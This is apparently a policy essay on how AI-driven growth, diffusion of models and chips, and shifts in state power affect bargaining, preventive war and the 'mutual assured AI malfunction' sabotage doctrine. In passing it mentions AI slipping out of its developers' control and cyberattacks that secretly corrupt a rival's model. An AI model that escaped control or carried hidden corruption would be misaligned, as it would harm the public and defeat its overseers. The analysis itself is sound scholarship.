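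*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) argues that for most actors each additional unit of wealth soon matters less, and that the same is probably true of power for typical individuals. It says most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives. But people who fight their way to the top of a great power may not be typical.

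Bostrom and his co-authors also point out that growth makes generosity more affordable. If the world economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output would pay for a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive. One extremely rich state might be able to give the whole world an excellent standard of living for 0.1% of its GDP. Such a state could make many others better off under its lead than they would be after a war, at little cost to itself.

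The opposite view is that great wealth could make people greedier for resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts enormous gains from trade between groups that want different things. For example, one group could shape the Milky Way as it liked while another took all the other reachable galaxies, and each might get nearly everything it wanted. But mutual gains look much less likely if both groups value each additional unit of resources as much as the last (linear utility) and care about the distant future as much as the present. Great wealth may push people toward such preferences, because once they have satisfied their other desires, they are left with those that more resources can always serve.

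A government that had already made its citizens rich and safe might, for example, want to spread its religion or ideology as widely as possible, and twice the resources might spread it twice as far. The linear column of the table applies to that government, so a grab with a 60% chance of success is worth trying however much the total grows. Similar goals do not necessarily help either. In Forethought's example, two people who both care about worship but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer someone who mainly cares about the environment.

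### Whether the other side would resist

Drexler's warning that greed brings risk assumes that the other side will fight back, but the larger the growth, the less reason the other side has to fight. Suppose the total is now 100 and A demands 90% of the new total. B can accept, or it can fight, which would prevent the growth and leave B with 50. If the total grows by half, accepting gives B only 15, so B fights. Once the total grows more than fivefold, B does better by accepting. With thousandfold growth, B would get 10,000 by accepting, so A may not believe B's threat to give that up for the sake of fairness. De Gaulle had the same kind of leverage over his Common Market partners.

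A concern for relative gains would make B's threat easier to believe. If r is how much B minds each unit that A gains, B values A's offer at

9,950 − r × 89,950,

which is negative if r is above about 0.11. Even a mild dislike of A's gains is enough for B to refuse, though B would still accept an even split. A government that expects its rival to care a little about relative gains therefore has a reason to offer more than the minimum.

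B could also make the first demand. If both governments insist on 90%, they are playing Chicken. Growth increases what both would lose if neither backed down, but it doesn't determine which one should back down.

### What growth does to the bargaining range

In the earlier bargaining-range example, A had a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and war cost each side 10. Both preferred peace if A received between 50 and 70, a range equal to 20% of the prize. Suppose the prize grows tenfold, to 1,000, and A's chance of winning stays at 60%.

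| Effect of growth on the cost of war | Amounts for A that both prefer to war | Width as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Costs stay at 10 each | 590 to 610 | 2% |
| Costs rise to 100 each | 500 to 700 | 20% |
| Costs stay at 10 each, but war prevents the growth | 50 to 970 | 92% |

When the range is only 2%, small mistakes can rule out a deal. When it was 20%, a deal was possible unless the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 120%. Now the limit is 102%, so if each government overrates its chances by slightly more than one percentage point, no division satisfies both.

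Many losses from war would probably grow with the economy, because a richer country has more output to lose when the fighting is on its own soil. But automation could limit some losses. If robots did most of the fighting over a mine that robots also ran, few people would die, and the attacker might risk only some machines it could cheaply replace. Losses could then stay roughly fixed while the prize grew, which is the most dangerous case in the table.

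Diminishing utility widens the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war, because war is a gamble. Suppose A and B have even odds in a war that destroys nothing and gives the winner 90 and the loser 10. A government with linear utility would accept no less than 50 to avoid it. A government with logarithmic utility would accept anything above 30, because tripling 30 to 90 adds as much utility as cutting it to 10 removes. If both governments have logarithmic utility, both prefer any share between 30 and 70 to war. That range is 40% of the total before counting any destruction, and it stays at 40% however much the total grows.

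### How much growth to expect

Drexler uses thousandfold growth as an illustration, and its effect on governments depends heavily on how fast it happens. It would take about 200 years at 3.5% a year, which he gives as the usual growth rate of the world economy, and about 26 years at 30%.

Sytsma (2025) modelled two extreme scenarios for the research organisation RAND in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work and do research. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace workers and researchers completely, and companies can create more of them by buying computing power. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045, varying unknowns such as how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can support.

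| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean size of the economy in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

A minority of extreme runs pull up the Agent World averages. In some, the economy of 2045 is several orders of magnitude larger than in Tool World, while in about 2% of runs Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World. At the median rate of 4.6%, the economy becomes about 2.5 times larger in twenty years. In the test where a failed grab forfeits the growth, a government with logarithmic utility looking twenty years ahead would then need about a 60% chance of success, compared with about 40% in Tool World. The difference matters, but 60% is still far below the 92% needed with thousandfold growth.

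In the model, AI agents raise output both by adding to the workforce and by doing research, and the gains were much larger where they dominated research. Economies in which AI agents made up less than a quarter of researchers grew only slightly faster than Tool World. Where agents made up at least 90%, the advantage over Tool World in annual growth by 2045 was about ten times as large. New ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and only a huge research workforce could offset this. If Sytsma is right, growth might stay modest for years and then rise suddenly. Governments would then have to decide how to share abundance with little experience of it.

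Sytsma chose assumptions that favour growth. In Agent World, AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, people have solved how to keep AI under control, and the economy adjusts without unrest. The model also contains no rival countries, trade or war, so it cannot show who would receive the extra output.

The case for much faster growth rests on a feedback loop. An economy with more output can build more computers and run more AI researchers, who find ways to raise output further. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, but a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the hardware. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that output could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives. At the monthly rate, the economy would grow about a thousandfold in ten months.

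Sceptics reply that the slowest step sets the pace. Suppose developing a drug takes two years of analysis and then two years of clinical trials. Even if AI made the analysis instant, the trials would still take two years, so development would be only twice as fast. Sytsma reviews work by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who concluded that AI could greatly speed up innovation but that steps needing people might still cap growth. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points to annual growth over a decade. Electricity could be another limit, since Sytsma cites a forecast that AI data centres will need up to 327 gigawatts by 2030.

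William Nordhaus concluded in 2021, before the current generation of AI systems, that unlimited growth was not imminent. Acemoglu's low estimate is close to the result for Tool World, where AI remains an assistant. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether some essential work will still need people. If none does, past growth rates are a poor guide. The economy could grow faster than ever before and still take many decades to grow a thousandfold if even a few slow steps remain.

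### What growth cannot multiply

The goods that matter most to rival states are the ones whose supply cannot grow much. An economy a thousand times larger, for example, would still contain only one Taiwan. Even plentiful goods can be scarce in the economic sense, which *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains as having a price above zero. Scarcity in this sense never ends, because people still have to choose how to use resources, such as whether to spend $100 million on training an AI system or on relieving hunger.

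The economist Fred Hirsch called these "positional goods" in 1976. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) interprets the term to mean scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without lowering their quality, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch's examples include paintings by old masters, beautiful landscapes, leadership jobs and status symbols. Getting one usually depends on being richer or better qualified than the other people who want it, so a general rise in wealth does not make these goods easier to get.

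Hirsch thought that growth would make competition for these goods worse. Once people have enough food, clothing and shelter, they start to want suburban homes and superior jobs, which most of them cannot have. People could mostly ignore who got how much while growth made everyone better off, but Hirsch expected them to start fighting over distribution again. The competition also wastes effort. If everyone studies for two more years to win the same few jobs, no more people get them and everyone has lost two years. Tyssedal notes that such competition is only roughly zero-sum, since the nearly fixed supply can sometimes grow a little. The wasted effort can also make it negative-sum.

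Tyssedal has since argued, in *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026), that AI cannot end scarcity. Two other papers explain how scarcity might persist in an automated economy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as AI makes ordinary work cheap, people will put more value on status, authenticity and human contact. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) adds that lower production costs are not enough to create abundance if something else, such as land, remains scarce. People could consume a great deal while the owners of the scarce resource controlled access to it.

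States also compete for positional goods, including territory, control of narrow sea lanes, influence over smaller countries and the prestige of being first. Suppose A values doubling its share of some disputed islands as much as doubling its wealth. If its wealth is 50, it would spend up to 25 to double its share, because losing half its wealth would cancel the gain. If its wealth grows to 50,000, it would spend up to 25,000, a thousand times as much for the same islands.

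In his 2018 talk, Drexler predicted that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd in a future of great abundance. That is plausible for fish and gas, which a much richer country could replace. But the governments there also disagree about sovereignty and control of the shipping routes, and economic growth provides no substitute for either.

Growth could even make disputes over indivisible prizes harder to settle. Compensating the loser works only if the loser wants the money. If extra wealth means little to a government that is already extremely rich, its rival may be unable to offer enough to make it give up an island. The diminishing utility of wealth would then reduce greed but also make payments, the most useful tool for compromise, less effective.

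Drexler argues that nobody has to lose status if everyone's wealth grows by the same proportion. He suggested that billionaires could stay on top and build starships while the poorest people had "only" orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy a government that is content with its present position, but it would not satisfy one that expects to overtake its rival. Proportional growth is also a strong assumption, because one country may get the most advanced AI first.

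Drexler concedes in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". No amount of output can give two governments control over each other. But much of this desire comes from people's fear that others will use wealth against them. He proposes building defences so effective, and so plainly useless for attack, that a richer neighbour is no longer a threat. States could then escape the security dilemma even if their resources were very unequal.

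Most of Drexler's case depends on this proposal. Without it, the fear that Powell described would remain, because thousandfold growth would pay for many weapons. Drexler maintains that defence can win this contest but leaves the detailed argument for further work. Bostrom and colleagues, however, warn that superintelligence could lead to the discovery of cheap, easily built weapons that could destroy humanity, and wealth alone would not protect a state from them.

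## Whether the gains from AI would spread or stay with the leader

Growth gives both sides a reason to keep the peace only if both expect to share in it. Suppose A leads in AI, A and B each hold 50 today, and AI multiplies the total tenfold, to 1,000. With only 5% of the new total, B would be as rich as before, but A would hold 950, nineteen times as much. B would then have to bargain with A over islands and sea lanes, whose supply had not grown. If they divided these in proportion to wealth, B's share would fall from a half to a twentieth. B might reasonably prefer a smaller world economy in which it could still defend itself. If A promised to share more, it would face the usual commitment problem.

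Much therefore depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first developers to others. If AI spreads quickly, a follower can expect a large share of the gains without relying on anyone's promise to share them. If it spreads slowly, the first-mover advantage, the extra benefit of developing a technology before a rival, could last or even grow.

### What spreads the gains and what concentrates them

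A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that costs almost nothing to copy. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights fits on a portable drive, so a spy who stole the file would have the product of a very expensive training run. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough chips can run these "open-weight" models, modify them and build products on them. Rivals can also imitate a model they cannot download, either by reading the research behind it or by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

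Trade can spread the benefits without spreading the technology. A country that cannot build advanced AI can still buy AI services, and competition between suppliers would keep the price down. This would raise its people's living standards but leave its government dependent on foreign suppliers. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Sytsma (2026) notes that such imports could also weaken a lagging country's incentive to develop its own AI.

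Feedback loops can concentrate the gains with the leader. The company with the best model can use it to help design the next one. It also learns from its customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers who keep their weights private could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback, which developers who release their weights mostly don't see. Revenue from customers also pays for more chips, which can run more copies of the model for more customers.

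### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Sytsma built a mathematical model of two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, to work out when the forces that concentrate the gains from AI outweigh those that spread them. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" if its lead keeps widening by itself, so that nothing the follower can do would restore the balance in time to matter. The term refers only to economic strength and does not imply that the leader would use it to coerce anyone.

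The model follows three gaps between the blocs, which together determine the gap in income.

| Gap | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: how productive each worker is, human or AI | AI that improves AI; learning from AI in use | Copying and imitation |
| Deployment: how much AI the economy uses | Better technology | Adoption by the follower; shortages of hardware |
| Hardware: how much AI the chips, data centres and power supply can run | Investment paid for by higher income | Construction by the follower |

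In half of the simulations, other capital, such as ordinary machinery and buildings, adjusts slowly and adds a fourth gap. Sytsma measures every gap on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.10 means the leader is about 10% ahead, and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower.

The leader begins with a temporary head start. Once that has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the technology gap x and the deployment gap z change each year as follows:

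change in x = ax + bz

change in z = cx + dz

Here b is how much the leader learns from using more AI, and c is how much improvements in the technology increase its use. The number d is always negative, because followers adopt AI too. The number a is negative if copying is stronger than the leader's use of AI to improve AI, and positive if it is weaker.

Suppose imitation narrows each gap, with a and d both at −0.2, but each gap also widens the other, with b and c both at 0.3. If each gap starts at 0.10, imitation cuts it by 0.02 in the first year and the other gap adds 0.03, so both rise to 0.11. After 20 years the leader would have nearly twice as much as the follower on each measure. If investment responded quickly, the leader would also be nearly four times as rich as the follower. With b and c at only 0.1, both gaps would fall to 0.09 in the first year and keep shrinking.

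When a and d are both negative, the lead grows if bc is greater than ad. A leader can therefore extend its lead even if its technology leaks steadily, as long as it learns from its customers fast enough. If a is positive, the lead grows regardless of the other values.

Hardware shortages slow this loop, since a bloc cannot run more AI than its chips allow. But they can also protect the leader, because a richer bloc can buy more chips, use more AI, learn more from it and become richer still, while a poorer follower cannot afford to keep up.

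### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He simulated 4,000 paths over 20 years, 500 for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of investment.

| Head start | Converge, fast investment | Converge, slow investment | Hundredfold income gap, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap, slow investment |
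|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A path counts as converging if the gap tends to shrink by itself, even if it has not closed by year 20. A hundredfold gap would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades. Other paths fell between these extremes and diverged slowly, with the leader only about 30% richer on average by the end. A longer head start led to larger gaps but hardly changed how often the blocs converged. Slow investment mostly delayed the divergence.

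These percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions that Sytsma chose to try, not probabilities. The most important choice was the range for *a*, which he drew evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. As a result, AI that improves AI outran copying in about five eighths of the draws, and every one of those paths had to diverge.

About 2,500 paths had a positive a, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 paths with a negative a, more than half converged and only 82 (about 5%) reached a hundredfold gap. Nearly all of those 82 depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two came from the loop between learning and deployment alone, because growing use of AI usually ran into a shortage of chips. The model is therefore little help in estimating how likely extreme dominance is unless one already has a view on whether AI will speed up its own development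 faster than rivals can copy the results.

The evidence for the upper limit of 0.50 is thin. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times faster, that half of this progress would matter for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the same calculation would give about 0.1.

High values of a also produce absurd results, because the model sets no limit on the gap. If a gap of 0.10 grew by 30% a year, the leader's technology would be more than 100 million times as productive as the follower's after 20 years. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

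Like Sytsma's earlier growth model, this one assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and stays under control. It leaves out alliances, political reactions, and trade in goods and services between the blocs, and its coefficients stay the same for 20 years. There is no historical evidence for the values of b and c, which Sytsma drew from the range 0 to 1.

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times richer. The strongest policy he tried, restricting the leader's access to chips, supply chains and new infrastructure, prevented that gap in 93% of paths where a was negative, but in only 12% where a was positive. When AI improves AI, the lead grows from the research itself, and restrictions on hardware only slow its effects. Acting earlier helped more, but even then the strongest policy worked in only about a quarter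 of the paths where a was positive. The test favors the follower because it assumes that a country with a fifth of its rival's income could impose such restrictions and that they would work.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considered the more extreme possibility that the leading country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

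If two economies both grow at 3% a year, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson's argument depends on superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. If robots could also do physical work, this could happen through the feedback loop described earlier, in which extra output pays for more AI workers. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

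In his simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If Y₀ is its starting output and k sets the speed, its output after t years is

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

Suppose A starts with 60% of world output, B starts with 40%, and they do not trade. If k is 0.001, A initially grows at 6% a year and B at 4%.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
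| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

B becomes almost three times richer in 16 years but still falls far behind A. The formula gives A infinite output before year 17, so shortages of energy, land or materials would have to stop this growth at some point. Davidson's argument only requires the growth to last until A is far ahead.

The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with one another, they would behave like a single economy three times its size and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

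Davidson thinks an early lead in AI could give the United States a much larger share of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would put the United States at about 70%. The United States already produces 25% of world output, so its share can't rise eightfold, and the comparison makes sense only for the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio is now one to three. Multiplying it by eight gives eight to three, or about 73% of the total.

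Britain's rise is a weaker precedent than it sounds. Britain started with a very small share of world output and produced only about a tenth of it at its peak, which was never close to the threshold that Davidson's argument requires. The United States and Germany later overtook it using many of the same technologies.

A country with more than half of world output might still be unable to manage without the rest of the world. No country makes advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its former level. A leader with 60% of the total would still have 60%, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. But the damage might not be equal. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the rest of the world's fell from 40 to 20, the leader's advantage would be gone. Davidson considers a gradual separation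 more plausible than a sudden one. He also thinks a leader that could survive without trade might threaten to end it to negotiate terms that kept the leader on course to dominate.

### Why diffusion is the harder objection

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to his own argument. Followers only have to learn what the leader has already discovered. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades partly by adopting existing technologies. In AI, even an announcement can help followers. When OpenAI presented o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that the results improved with more computing power. According to Davidson, this alone made similar systems much easier to build.

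A government could try to stop the leaks, but it would have to prevent its own companies from making profitable sales. Britain tried something similar with its textile industry, banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English mill, emigrated anyway in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790.

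The location of factories is another reason to expect the gains to spread. Even if the United States had by far the best AI, most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials would be elsewhere. Davidson expects American AI systems to direct work in existing factories abroad, such as those in Germany, because both sides would gain so much. Most of the first advanced robots would then be outside the United States, and they would build the next generation there.

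Who profits from this arrangement depends on whether AI suppliers compete. Suppose German factories produce goods worth 100, and American AI could raise that to 300 at a cost of 20 to the supplier. A monopoly supplier could charge almost 200 and keep nearly all the gain. If several suppliers competed, the price might fall close to 20, leaving the German firms with about 180 of the gain. But the American companies might use their profits to buy the factories, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy the new machines.

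Members of a bloc that outgrew everyone else might also worry about being left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson doubts that this fear alone would keep the 100 together, since the 51 might share an ideology or find ways to make binding commitments, and a single country could stop its own regions from breaking away.

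Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to block the spread of AI. He considers it most likely that the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, would make this effort against authoritarian countries by extending the existing controls on AI chips. A lead gained this way might become permanent if the leader then claimed most of the resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. He deliberately does not address whether other states would go to war to prevent this.

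### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models can be used to measure diffusion, because it is public when anyone could first download a model of a given ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of leading open-weight models on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched them. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

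The lag changes with each release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, and then grew by a day each day. The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cyber skills, which matter most to security agencies. Public tests may also understate the lag, since developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions.

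A few months can also mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task they could complete. That length was doubling every five and a half months for closed models, so the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one could. All of these estimates compare publicly available models. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap between the laboratories is probably larger.

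Even with these corrections, AI models are spreading faster than in any of RAND's simulations. The strongest copying Sytsma considered (a = −0.30) takes more than two years to halve a technology lead. The comparison is imperfect because his technology gap measures the productivity of a whole economy, while a benchmark measures only what a model can do. But a government that looked only at models would have good reason to think today's AI leaders cannot keep their advantage for long.

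### Why chips and factories take longer to copy

A follower that downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and chips are spreading much more slowly than models. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. Each of Huawei's best chips has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's. In total, Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind until at least 2030. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and China probably won't have its own version before 2030.

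Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated from satellite images of cooling equipment that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

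If both countries had the same model, the United States could use its greater computing power to run about seven copies for every one in China. The extra copies could design drugs, write software or search for weaknesses in computer networks. Once each copy can do the work of an employee, computing power determines the size of the workforce, so this advantage matters far more than it did when AI mostly answered questions.

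The shortage of chips could also put followers' models further behind. Followers have kept up with much less computing power partly because copying takes less of it than discovery. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists three other sources of help for Chinese companies: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the answers of American models. In November 2026 the US government and the American AI companies moved to block all three. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. If AI systems take over more of the research, the country that can run more of them should also discover more.

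More money can shorten construction only so much. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip plant and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. A government that learned of a breakthrough could have a copy of the model within months but still wait years for the chips and data centres to run it on the leader's scale. Robots might eventually build such plants much faster, but building the robots would also take time.

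These physical limits do not always favour the country with the best AI. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's rapid construction of power stations could help it narrow the gap, while American data centres often wait for a connection to the grid. China also makes more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. Davidson thinks China could pass half of world output if it led in AI, particularly if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up. If chips became plentiful while factories remained scarce, the country with the second-best model might collect more of the gains than the country with the best one.

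## Rapid shifts in power and the incentive to attack early

A government that expects its rival's lead in AI to keep growing may consider a preventive war, because it would be weaker next year. Powell showed that whether it fights depends on how much power shifts at once.

### A two-period example

Suppose A and B have a prize of 100 to divide today and another prize of 100 to divide later. A has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only a 40% chance later. War costs each side 10, and the winner keeps both prizes. Fighting now is therefore worth

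0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to A.

B is the rising state, so it wants to avoid a war now and can offer A all of today's prize. Once B is stronger, it will offer only what A could expect from fighting then, which is 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Peace is therefore worth up to 100 + 30 = 130 to A, and A has no reason to attack.

AI could make the later prize much larger.

| Later prize | A's payoff from fighting now | A's payoff from peace, if B concedes everything today |
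|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 130 |
| 200 | 170 | 170 |
| 1,000 | 650 | 490 |

If the later prize is 1,000, A would rather fight. B can concede at most 100 today, which is too little to make up for A's weaker claim on the later prize. In Drexler's examples, growth favoured peace because fighting put the growth at risk. Here, growth gives A a reason to fight now, to secure its share before B is strong enough to take most of it.

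War is worth 650 to A and 430 to B, and there is 1,100 to divide, so both sides would still prefer any deal that gives A between 650 and 670. But to get A to 650, B would have to hand over all of today's prize and promise at least 550 of the later one. When the time came, B could break its promise, offer 390 and keep the other 160, which is more than all of today's prize.

Patell and Guest see the same difficulty in any American promise not to misuse powerful AI. If AI brings enormous growth, a financial penalty that looks severe now may look trivial by the time a government is tempted to break the promise. A rival might also believe today's leaders but doubt that their successors, or the same people with far more power, would keep it.

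A has less reason to attack early if war would destroy part of the growth. If only an early war would do such damage, A would prefer peace again when that war would destroy more than about 27% of the later prize. If a later war would be just as destructive, A's threat to fight later would be weaker and B could offer it less, so A would prefer peace only when war would destroy more than 80% of the prize. That threshold would fall to 12% if B instead gave A as much as it could without itself preferring war. A's choice therefore depends heavily on how B would treat it after becoming the stronger state.

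All these figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real pair of states. They assume that both governments know the odds, are certain that power will shift, and value the later prize as highly as one available today. They also assume that B cannot slow its own rise, borrow against the later prize or give A anything beyond today's prize. One war is assumed to settle everything permanently, with fixed costs that do not grow with the economy, and both governments are assumed to have linear utility.

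### Why speed matters

The same total shift in power need not cause a war if it happens slowly. Suppose that instead of one later prize of 1,000, ten more prizes of 100 arrive one after another, and A's chance of winning falls by two percentage points each time. The total is still 1,100, and A's chance still ends at 40%. Fighting now is worth 650 to A, as before. Taking today's prize and fighting in the next period would be worth

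100 + 0.58 × 1,000 − 10 = 670.

A does better to wait, both now and in every later period, so B can keep the peace by paying in instalments. If A's chance fell to 40% before the second prize arrived, waiting would be worth only 490, so A would attack at once.

Powell's general rule is that fighting breaks out when the shift in power in one period is larger than the surplus the two sides preserve by not fighting. In one version of his model, the states divide a new prize every period, forever. If they are very patient and a war would destroy 10% of the value of all the prizes, the declining state attacks once its chance of winning is about to drop by more than roughly 11 percentage points. Patience has the same effect as growth in the two-period example, because both make today's concession small compared with what is at stake later.

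### Could AI shift power this fast?

The 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known argument that advanced AI could shift power rapidly. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes their warning that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". They expected superintelligence to bring weapons that could make one state militarily dominant.

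Researchers call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest use to mean the ability to get one's way by every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A state would gain it through the feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems. Rendall and colleagues point out that such systems could also copy themselves, so they might soon outnumber people as well as outthink them. In the two-period example, A's chance of winning might then fall to almost nothing within months.

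Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks this world is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive in some fields long before others. In his view, even a brilliant system would struggle with biology or strategy, where many causes interact and chance matters. People would still have to validate its discoveries and manufacture its designs, which could take years. If he is right, AI's effect on power would resemble the example with ten small shifts, and rivals would have time to adjust.

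Fearon argues in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues that even if AGI worked out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well, someone would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. The slow spread of chips and factories also supports the view that military power would shift gradually. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because a government can use new software almost as soon as it exists. Fearon allows that a state that could disable its enemy's command systems while protecting its own might gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while.

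### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang concluded that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence. A rival that kept control of its system could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. They called this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argued that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They wanted governments to use MAIM deliberately, while also keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and staying competitive.

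Sabotage could start with cyberattacks that spoil a training run or secretly corrupt a model, and escalate to destroying data centres or chip supplies. Ideally, no government would need to carry out these attacks, because each would avoid provocative projects that it expected others to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that this deterrence works only if each side can see the other's projects clearly and disrupt them. Governments could make it more stable by improving both abilities.

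The threat of sabotage is more believable against a bid for complete dominance than against an ordinary lead. This example ignores today's prize and assumes that sabotage would prevent both the shift in power and the growth. If A lets B's project succeed, it gets 390 of a prize of 1,000. If A sabotages the project, it keeps its 60% chance of winning a war, but the prize is only 100, so fighting is worth 50 to A. A therefore gains from sabotage only if B's success would cut A's chance of winning below 6%. The threat would be more believable if A could build the same AI soon afterwards and get the growth for itself.

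Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubted that either superpower could carry out the threat, and they feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Neither could be sure when to attack, because AI progress has no obvious threshold and intelligence about it is unreliable. A state that reached superintelligence before an attack might also be able to block it, so each side has a reason to hurry and to hide its work.

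Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each superpower could retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise another problem in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Deterrence by sabotage works only if the important decision-makers already believe the threat, and there may always be someone who is unaware of it. They also expect this deterrence to be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. A project that needs an enormous data centre today might later fit into a building too inconspicuous to spot by satellite. Still, they think the delay would help by leaving more time to solve technical safety problems, and they point out that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

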